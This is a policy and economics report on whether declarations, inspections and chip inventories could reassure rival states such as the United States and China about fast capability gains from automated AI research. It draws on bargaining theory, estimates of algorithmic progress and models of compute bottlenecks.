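# Reassuring rival states about sudden AI capability jumps from automated research

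## Why states fear a rival's automated AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop better AI, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. It could change how fast a country's AI improves. A government that judges its AI systems about equal to a rival's today may still worry that the rival's research will soon run many times faster than its own, shifting the economic and military balance in the rival's favor. Writers on the subject mostly have the United States and China in mind.

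### What there is to automate

A new AI model begins with an idea for changing the network's design, the data it learns from, or the method by which it learns. Researchers turn the idea into code and test it in experiments, most of which are small training runs that show whether the change helps. Many ideas fail at this stage, and those that pass go into a full-scale training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. Training builds or changes a model, while running a finished model is called inference, whether the user is a paying customer or a research agent inside the company.

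AI can help with every step of AI research. Coding is the easiest to automate, because a person can describe a program and have the system write and debug it. To automate experiments, a system has to launch the runs, read the results and decide what to try next. To automate ideas, it has to judge which questions deserve an experiment, which is the part researchers are most reluctant to give up. During the large training run, agents can watch for faults and restart failed jobs, but the run still requires the chips.

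CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development as automation. That includes both a company whose engineers use a coding assistant and a company whose agents run whole projects overnight, which would alarm a rival to very different degrees. CSET also reports that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, a practice called internal deployment. A foreign government may therefore be looking at an older model while the company is already using its successor.

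Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Axios reported in August 2026 that the industry had not fully achieved this, because people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing (*AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*). An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that such a loop would cause. Takeoff is the period in which automated research takes AI from roughly human level at AI research to far beyond it.

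An intelligence explosion is "software-only" if it needs no additional chips. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of computing power in the largest training runs at about 4.5 times a year, and the gain from better algorithms at about 3 times a year. On these figures, effective compute grows more than tenfold annually. In a software-only explosion, only the algorithms improve. Research agents find better algorithms, which let the same chips support more agents or cleverer ones, and these find the next improvement sooner.

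The case for expecting something like this rests on a difference in growth rates. According to the same paper, human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the research effort of AI systems would, on current trends, be growing at least 25-fold a year when it equals the human total. The argument could fail if the trends end before that point, or if extra thinking doesn't lead to extra progress while experiments stay slow or chips stay scarce.

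Whether an intelligence explosion will happen is disputed. Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed even on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau, and because their views rested on different assumptions about how research works, new data might not resolve the disagreement. CSET concludes that it may be difficult to detect an explosion in advance or to rule one out, and a nervous government will find the difficulty of ruling one out more troubling.

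### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notification, declaration or visit, that reduces a rival's uncertainty about capabilities or intentions. Governments developed these measures during the Cold War. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, states from both blocs agreed to announce large military manoeuvres in advance, so that nobody would mistake an exercise for the start of an invasion. The Stockholm document of 1986 tightened the rules and added on-site inspections. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) mentions other measures, such as direct telephone lines for nuclear crises, reports on arms transfers, and agreed rules for how hostile navies behave when they meet at sea.

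Their paper records a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted to carry the idea over to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The participants proposed:

- crisis hotlines, and a shared record of incidents
- model and system cards, in which a developer sets out a model's intended uses, its limits and its test results
- watermarks and other marks of origin on AI-made content
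- joint red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour) and table-top crisis exercises
- shared datasets and evaluations, chiefly for safety

Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that hotlines and system cards have limits. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defense secretary. Outsiders have trouble verifying system cards, and an adversary may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report its models' abilities.

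The proposals address accidents, forged content and misread intentions, but they also leave states uncertain about how fast AI will improve. Even an honest system card describes only one model at one date. A rival could study every published card and still not know how soon the next model would arrive or how much better it would be.

### The peace that comes after

The gap matters because misunderstanding is only one cause of conflict. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states fight when war is costly and there should always be some settlement that both sides prefer. He finds two convincing answers. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve and have reasons to misrepresent it, a problem that confidence-building measures address. The second is a commitment problem, in which a good bargain exists but one side will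 later have an incentive to break it, and no higher authority can make it comply.

A coming shift in power is a commitment problem of this kind. In Fearon's account the declining state understands its rival perfectly well, and the two agree about where power is heading, which is part of the trouble. Nor does the declining state strike because it expects an attack later. It fears the peace that it will have to accept once the rival has grown strong. Fearon's illustration is 1914, when German leaders ran grave risks partly because Russian military power was growing. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would not keep the promise. (He doubts that this logic produced the war by itself. It made Berlin more willing to gamble.)

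Invented numbers show the mechanism. Two states divide a stake worth 100 in each of ten periods. Today they are equally strong, and a conflict would destroy a fifth of the stake for good, so each would come away with 40 a period, 400 in all. After the first period the rival's AI will jump ahead. From then on the rival could take 85 of every 100 by force at almost no cost to itself, so it will never settle for less, and the state can count on 15 at most. The best that peace can bring the state is therefore the whole 100 now and 15 in each of the nine periods after the jump:

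$$100 + 9 \times 15 = 235.$$

Fighting now would bring the state 400. A split of 45 to 55 in every period would give the state 450 and the rival 550, leaving both better off than if they fought. The rival would gladly sign this deal today, but one period later it would have every reason to break it. Both sides know this, so the rival's promise is worthless.

A smaller jump could remove the state's reason to strike. If some limit on the rival's gains left the state able to count on 34 a period, peace would be worth up to 406, compared with 400 for fighting now. A slower shift of the same size would also work. If the state's prospects in a conflict fell from 40 to 15 in steps of 5, one step a period, it could collect up to 100 now and still fight for 35 in each of the nine remaining periods, for a total of up to 415. Waiting would also be the better choice at every later step, even though the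 rival would end up just as far ahead.

Fearon gives the condition in general form. Let $p_1$ be the rival's chance of winning now and $p_2$ its chance after the shift, $c$ the cost of conflict to the declining state, and $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, the weight that both states put on the next period relative to this one. Attacking now is rational for the declining state if

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c(1-\delta)^2.$$

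Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power also lie behind surprise attacks and wars over strategic territory. He compares the shift from one period to the next with the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus what each side could secure by force. If conflict destroys a fraction $d$ of the stake and states care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining state fights when $\Delta(1-d) > d$, where $\Delta$ is the one-step rise in its rival's chance of winning. If conflict would destroy a fifth of the stake, the threshold is a rise of 25 percentage points.

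*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to a race for superintelligence and finds the commitment problem the more dangerous of them. War between nuclear powers would bring enormous losses, and in both formulas high losses deter the declining state from attacking. But a frightened state has options short of invasion, such as limited strikes, covert action, sanctions, or a crash programme of its own. The commitment problem may well lead to a reckless race long before it leads to war.

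Fearon also argues that a rising state can gain by limiting the sources of its new strength, or by handing some of them over, because this may avert an attack. European powers once did this with territory and called it "compensation". The equivalent for automated research would be a limit that keeps the capability jump small or slow, which would reassure a rival only to the extent that the rival could verify it.

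### What an inspector learns

Better information can make a conditional bargain possible, but it cannot directly solve a commitment problem. An inspection that confirmed a rival's coming leap would make matters worse. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) works out when information makes such a bargain possible.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret while another watches. In each period, the secret effort has some chance of succeeding and some chance of being caught. The watcher offers concessions as long as it sees no cheating and withdraws them if it does. The bargain holds only if the chance of detection is high enough, a condition they call the transparency requirement. The requirement gets stricter the faster a state can arm and the more a success would change the balance of power. If the fears about automated research are right, it would make the requirement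 stricter in both ways.

Adding inspectors does not always make an arms control agreement possible, because inspectors see more than they came to check. A visit meant to prove that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also show how to attack the base or reveal how weak the army is. Past a certain level of openness, the watching state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. That limit is the security requirement. No agreement is possible, however it is worded, unless the openness needed to prove compliance is below this limit.

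Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections of the 1990s because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured anyone as a result, and this contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count without inspectors, but failed to limit armies and air forces.

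How well a limit on a technology can be verified depends heavily on the technology's physical form. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing fissile material, which requires a few large, slow plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which is a small, quick job that could be done at many military bases. They make the same contrast between warships and cyber weapons. Data centres resemble the fissile material plants, but an improved training method is much more like the weapons work, and an inspector who understood it well enough to judge its effect could also copy it for their own state. Civilian use adds to the difficulty because states want to curb costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception*.

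Coe and Vaynman correctly argue that if inspection revealed no sensitive information, a deal would be possible even where one side could arm swiftly and the other could respond only slowly, because the slow side would be no worse off than without a deal. But this offers limited reassurance to a state that fears a decisive leap, because that state wants to be able to respond and needs early warning to do so.

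### Four questions for any measure

These arguments supply a test for anything that a state might declare, limit or open to inspection.

1. Does the measure bear on the rate of progress? The danger in the example came from the size and speed of the jump. A stock declaration, which states how many chips, data centres or models a country holds at a given date, may be accurate and still leave that danger where it was.
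2. Can the rival check it? The rising state has a motive to understate its progress, so its word will not do. The rival needs its own satellites and spies, or access that the other side grants, and it has to worry about a covert project, meaning AI development in facilities that the other side never declared.
3. Would the check come in time? What counts is the response window, the time a state has to act between detecting a rival's secret advance and that advance becoming decisive. An annual visit is of little use against a takeoff that lasts a few months.
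4. Does checking give away secrets? If the evidence that proves restraint also teaches the rival how to catch up, or shows it what to sabotage, the state under inspection will refuse, and it will have good reason to.

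## Declarations of chips, data centres and models

The simplest thing a government could offer a nervous rival is a list of how many AI chips the country has, which data centres house them and which models its developers have built. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how two governments that distrust each other could check such a list. They assume that a cheating state might spend billions of dollars on deception.

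### What goes into the inventory

In the low-technology version, each country reports the location of every data centre that houses AI chips, counts the chips inside, and keeps an up-to-date registry of the chips' owners and locations. The definition of an AI chip is borrowed from American export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether its maker markets it for data centres. This excludes most gaming cards and ordinary processors.

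Chips differ widely in computing power, so the count needs a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, named after an Nvidia data-centre chip. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, analysts divide a chip's peak number of low-precision operations per second by the H100's. The result leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

Scher and Thiergart prefer counting chips to counting data centres. More than 80% of data centre power goes to non-AI work, and some data centres run classified government networks, so a list of all medium and large ones would be long, sensitive and mostly irrelevant. Developers can also train one model across several sites, so the size of any single data centre is a poor guide.

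Models are the least developed part of the idea. A state could declare each model's date, the computing power used to train it, and its test results. But the rival would want to know that the model it was shown is the one in use, and that the tests measure what it fears. Scher and Thiergart think secure hardware could eventually verify that the model is the same one. They are less hopeful about the tests, because the science of evaluating models is still young.

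### Checking the count

Suppose a state declares chips at one site and then quietly moves some of them elsewhere. Inspectors can catch this by visiting and looking for a random sample of the registered chips by their serial numbers. If 2% of the chips are missing, a sample of 150 will include at least one of them with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 0.95.$$

Inspectors need not sample more chips at a larger data centre, so a visit is manageable even at a very large site. Between visits, cameras and jointly monitored gates could keep the chips in place, and both have precedents in nuclear treaties.

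Sampling can't find chips that the state never declared, so the rival also needs supply records. The number of chips a country declares should equal the number it has made and imported, minus the number it has exported and scrapped. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also proposes comparing declared clusters with distribution records, backed by satellite images. States can do part of this without a treaty. In August 2026 the Washington think tank IFP (Institute for Progress) recommended that the American government track sales of American chips and that its intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power unilaterally.

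Servers in known places could also help to locate a chip by sending it a signal and timing the reply, which puts an upper limit on its distance from each server. The chip would have to sign its replies with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart expect secure versions to be at least two years away.

The millions of chips already in use are the harder problem, because nobody has tracked them centrally. *AI Chip Owners*, a public database from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimates who owns them. To divide Nvidia's sales among the largest American buyers, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, then applies analysts' estimates and compares them with the buyers' capital spending.

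*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch's figures to assess how many AI chips can be accounted for. Of the 20.2 million worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. It had matched only 15% of the total to specific sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment, and can do so reliably above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, as long as nobody has tried to hide them.

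### What the count leaves out

A rival would learn little about how chips are used from even a perfect inventory of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. Research and training used the larger share in 2024, but in 2025 the chips were split about evenly between that work and serving customers. If a company with an even split moved a quarter of all its chips from serving customers to research and training, its computing power for that work would rise by half, but its declaration would stay the same. Ownership is no better a guide, since most leading developers rent their chips, and a state that declares the chips on its own territory may omit those its companies rent abroad.

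A list of models has a similar gap. IFP warns that automated research could widen the distance between the models a company uses internally and those it releases. The inventory might list an unreleased model by name and date, and the rival would still not know whether the model could run a research project unaided.

The largest omission is the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose state A declares 2 million chips and makes its algorithms three times as efficient each year. State B declares 1 million and, with the help of automated research, improves its algorithms tenfold. If we count effective compute in chips running today's algorithms, then after $t$ years A has $2 \times 3^t$ million and B has $1 \times 10^t$ million. They are level when

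$$2 \times 3^t = 10^t, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(10/3)} \approx 0.58 \text{ years},$$

which is about seven months. After a year A has the equivalent of 6 million chips and B has 10 million. Neither has bought a chip or told a lie, and every number in both declarations is what it was at the start. (American and Soviet negotiators met a version of this problem when they froze the number of missile launchers but left the number of warheads on each missile free.)

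A more accurate count of B's chips would hardly help A. If B had hidden another 100,000 chips, a tenth of its declared stock, it would catch up with A only about a month sooner. An error in A's estimate of B's rate of improvement matters far more.

### How fast algorithms improve

Published estimates of that rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of 2 to 6 times a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year, according to the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

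Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show where such numbers come from. They combine the results of 38 benchmarks into a single capability score $C$ for each model, and relate it to the computing power $F$ used in training:

$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

Here $k$ is the value of extra computing, and $b$ rises as algorithms and data improve. They estimate $k$ from families of models that a developer trained by the same recipe at different sizes, and obtain 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ has been rising by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6. But they had only three families, which imply factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the uncertainty range runs from 1 to 50. For the models with the best algorithms for their date, the central estimate is 9.

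Anson Ho, the lead author, gave a higher estimate in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, and he reports that estimates for the main stage of training range from 1.1 to 300. The rate is hard to estimate because developers rarely publish how much computing they used, benchmarks become outdated within a year or two, and hardly any public data exist on the later stages of training, where much recent progress has come from. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published a central estimate of 60 times a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability, though the result depends on the author's subjective weighting of the levels.

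The table puts these central figures into the example. State A still improves threefold a year, and only B's rate changes.

| B's yearly improvement | Who gives this figure for the field | B overtakes A after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | never |
| 4 times | Amodei | 29 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 12 months |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 7 months |
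| 60 times | MIRI | under 3 months |

These estimates describe how fast the whole field has moved, mostly with people doing the research, so A can't use them to work out how fast an automated rival would move. But when specialists disagree this much about the other factor, A could infer little from a chip count.

### Effective compute and capability

A state that overtakes its rival in effective compute also gains only a small lead in capability at first. In Ho and colleagues' formula, capability rises with the logarithm of computing power. If both states put the same share of their chips into their best model, B's lead of 10 to 6 after a year amounts to about 0.09 points, on a scale where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 points apart. After two years the lead is 100 to 18, or about 0.29 points. That is more than a quarter of the distance between those two models, so by then A might have good reason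 to be frightened.

The yearly multiplier may not be the same for everyone, either. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations on small models and could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. They argue that most of the rest came from two changes that help more as training runs grow, chiefly the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They had to extrapolate a long way from their small experiments. But if they are right, a tenfold yearly gain is a much bolder assumption for a fixed stock of chips than for a growing one, and state B would have trouble achieving that gain.

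Some measured gains come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI cites an early case in which the small model kept 97% of the large one's ability with 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps a follower catch up quickly, but it doesn't get anyone past the best existing model, because the developer needs that model to copy from.

Automated research also depends on inference costs, which determine how many agents a country can run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. A single figure for effective compute does not distinguish between training a more capable AI researcher and running more copies of the current one.

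### The case for counting anyway

An inventory is still useful because the number of chips limits what a state can train at any given date. That limit loosens as algorithms improve. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later if algorithms improved threefold a year, or 100 if they improved tenfold a year. A rival would therefore have to reassess every few months what the declared chips could train, but without a declaration it would have no chip count to base that assessment on.

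Stricter measures, such as capping the computing power used for research or checking what declared chips are doing, also require a list of existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter any control regime through declarations, so that investigators can concentrate on the undeclared ones. If inspectors also track all new chips from the factory, the search for hidden chips has to succeed only once, at the start.

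The most persuasive argument, I would say, concerns large hidden sites.

A large data centre in a satellite photograph is not suspicious today, because every big economy is building them. Once a state has declared all its AI sites, it would have to explain any undeclared building with the kind of cooling plant AI chips need. Declarations can reassure rivals only up to a point, because investigators might fail to trace about a million chips worldwide, which would equal state B's entire declared stock.

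### The four questions

Declarations give only weak evidence about the rate of progress. Repeated chip counts show how fast hardware is growing but not how fast algorithms are improving. Dated test results for each new model would reveal more. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two or three months. If automated research raised State B's yearly gain from threefold to tenfold, its pace of growth would roughly double, and A might have four or five months' notice before B drew level. This assumes that B promptly and honestly declares test results for its best unreleased models. The method also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulated cases where growth had not sped up, so it would be a poor basis for a decision in a crisis.

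A rival with inspectors and supply records can check the declared chip count fairly well, but without them it sees much less. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that satellites and spies can reveal the broad shape of a state's investment in computing and power, but can't reliably show what the computers are doing. The rival would have to take the declaring state's word for the share of chips given to research and the quality of the algorithms.

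Declarations give earlier warning of new hardware than of better training methods. New chips take more than a year to make up most of a country's stock, so a quarterly count would reveal a hardware build-up early. But a better training method can take effect in the next training run. In the example, an annual declaration would arrive five months after B had overtaken A, and it would give the same number as last year's.

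The main attraction of counting chips is that it reveals few secrets. An inspector who reads serial numbers learns nothing about training methods. A list of sites would be useful to a saboteur, but the largest ones are visible from space anyway. Scher and Thiergart advise states to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities so that inspections remain possible. Letting a rival test an unreleased model is riskier, because it could expose the model's abilities and weaknesses, and the model itself if security failed. A state might therefore agree to list its best research model but refuse to let anyone examine it.

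## Whether a shortage of computing power would slow a takeoff

In the chip-counting example, state B overtook state A by making its algorithms ten times as efficient each year on a fixed stock of chips. That may be impossible, because research agents can propose thousands of new training methods but the developer still needs chips to test them. If progress requires a fixed ratio of experiments to ideas, automated research would help B little until it bought more chips. An unchanged chip count could then give A some reassurance, but not if good enough agents can make do with fewer or smaller experiments.

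### Research as a production process

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat AI research the way economists treat a factory. Two inputs go in: computing power for experiments, $K$, and cognitive labour, $L$, meaning the thinking that people or AI systems do. Together they produce research effort, $F$, and the quality of the algorithms, $A$, improves at the rate

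$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a constant. When $\phi$ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work.

Whether a shortage of computing power would slow a takeoff depends mainly on how well labour can replace computing, which economists express as the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. It is the percentage by which a company minimising its costs raises its ratio of computing to staff when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. At zero, the two inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels. Below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one eventually stops progress however much there is of the other. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough AI agents can make up for any shortage of computing.

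Now suppose that a developer builds an AI system as good as a human researcher. The number of copies it can run is its inference computing multiplied by $A$ and divided by the cost of one copy, so the workforce grows as the algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu hold the number of chips constant and ask when the resulting loop leads to explosive growth. With $\gamma$ as the weight of computing in research effort, the condition is

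- $\phi > 1$, if $\sigma$ is below 1
- $\phi + (1-\gamma)\lambda > 1$, if $\sigma$ equals 1
- $\phi + \lambda > 1$, if $\sigma$ is above 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\phi$ is 0.4, $\lambda$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. With substitutes the sum is 1.2 and growth explodes, but at an elasticity of exactly 1 the sum is 0.8 and it doesn't. With complements only the 0.4 counts, because adding agents can't raise research effort beyond a fixed limit. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a human research team of constant size could set off an explosion without AI.

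### One set of data, opposite answers

To estimate $\sigma$, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to changing prices. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, with headcounts from a business database, wages from company accounts and job postings, and chip rental prices. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over that decade, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose, as would be expected if they could replace people with computing. The estimated elasticity is 2.58.

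They then changed only the measure of experiments. The experiments that matter may be those near the size of the largest models, because a trick that works on a small model may fail on a big one. This version therefore counts the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research computing divided by its training computing. Chips became cheaper, but the largest training runs grew faster still, so the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, so they evidently couldn't replace them with staff. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

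The split held in most of the checks. For DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, the two estimates were 2.30 and −0.01. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, the higher estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although a value below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes.

The research computing figures are the weakest part of the data. A press report put OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 at a third of its spending on training, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had been constant. But the near-frontier version is meant to show how companies cope when near-frontier experiments become scarcer, and assuming a constant ratio keeps the number of those experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could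 be "badly wrong". Its very close fit to the data is weak evidence, because they derived research computing from training computing, so the same series appears on both sides of the equation. The ratio itself is also in doubt. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

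The estimate of 2.58 is also unreliable. If raw computing power were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should have made no difference, but it reversed the result. Data on four companies' past spending can't establish which version is right.

### How low the ceiling might be

The sceptics' case can hold even if the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour is above zero. Epoch AI argued in a blog post that inputs are complements in much of the economy and probably in AI research too. It had no good estimate for AI, so it used one from American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. It concluded that, with a value like that, a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold.

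Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, turns such elasticities into speeds. If computing and labour have equal weight and the chips stay the same, then for any elasticity below 1 the pace of software progress can never exceed

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

times its present level, even with unlimited labour. The table applies the same formula to a thousandfold increase in labour as well.

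| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 330 times | no ceiling |

The dividing line at 1 matters less than the theory implies. Whitfill and Wu's figure of 0.89 is below the line, so it counts as complementary, but it would still allow a pace more than 300 times today's.

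Forethought thinks the true elasticity lies between about 0.83 and 1. Economists measure it where the ratio of labour to capital varies perhaps twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers and leave out the effect of workers becoming cleverer. In a small survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed that replacing a company's median researchers with people as good as its best would speed up progress sixfold. Long-run estimates also tend to be higher than short-run ones, possibly because firms need time to reorganise around whatever has become plentiful, which may take a factory years but might take fast-thinking agents only weeks.

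The argument about experiments is more contested. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the supposedly scarce supply of experiments grows along with labour. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that these need more computing power as the frontier advances. Forethought answers that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has shrunk for a decade, because training runs outgrew the supply of chips, yet progress did not slow. This is good evidence against an elasticity of substitution of zero between computing power and labour, but weaker evidence against one of 0.7, since companies were hiring quickly over the same years and the new staff could have made up for part of the shortage.

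Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. He thinks unlimited superhuman researchers could probably speed up today's work at least tenfold, given how much they could save by designing better experiments, stopping hopeless ones early and tuning every part of the software. He formed this judgement partly in conversation with AI researchers, and he allows that a sceptic could reject it. Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

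### The time round the loop

In models like Whitfill and Wu's, progress is continuous, and each improvement instantly speeds up the next. Progress in the explosive cases becomes infinite by a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, but the shape of the curve affects how much warning a rival would get.

Real AI systems improve in steps, one round of the loop at a time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the duration of one such round the generation time and writes $T_n$ for the $n$th round. He proves that capability reaches a singularity only if

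$$T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$$

adds up to a finite number and the gains, added together, have no upper limit. Generation times therefore have to shrink towards zero, and quickly. Larger gains per round can't compensate. A loop that always takes three months goes round four times a year, and four finite improvements come to a finite improvement, however large each one is.

Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems doing research need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster machines, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after it six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would occur within four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the process reaches that limit after three and a half years. Speed then doubles four times a year, a 16-fold annual gain,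 which is still extremely fast growth but no longer accelerating.

Ord thinks there is probably some limit to how short the loop of AI improving AI can get. An agent can rewrite its own supporting software in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and the gains would soon run out unless the model itself improved. New training methods take months to produce gains, and new chip-making machinery can take decades. He therefore thinks an explosion may have several phases: steady growth at human speed, acceleration while the loop shortens, steady growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

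This should not reassure a fearful state much. Ord points out that even without a singularity, automated research running ten times as fast as human research would bring a decade of progress each year. But his result does suggest asking how long a rival takes to complete each generation. Quarterly reports might cover every generation if a full round takes three months, but they would miss most of them if it takes two weeks. Ord proposes that governments consider requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

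### Whether the loop feeds itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask how close the feedback has come to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first quantity is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1 because they estimate that efficiency and effort have both been tripling each year. The last quantity is the effect of more efficient algorithms on capability. They put it at about 6.5, measuring capability on Epoch's index, which builds on the benchmark score of Ho and colleagues. For the product of the three quantities to exceed 1, the middle one, the extra research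 effort that one more point of capability brings, has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The threshold is 15% because at that rate each round of the loop adds about as much as the one before. If a one-point gain in a model's score raises research effort by 15%, the extra effort eventually makes the algorithms 15% more efficient, which adds 6.5 × 0.15, or about one more point. If each point raised effort by more than 15%, each round would bring a bigger gain than the last.

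Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies could not clearly show that AI saved engineers time. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$ per point, or 9%. On these numbers, the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing.

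The margin is thinner than it looks. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses, and research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which is below 9%. But the fourfold gain comes from employees' reports about their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. If the true gain is twofold, the figure is about 4% per point, well below both thresholds. "Not yet" is probably the right answer, but a government could not safely rely on it.

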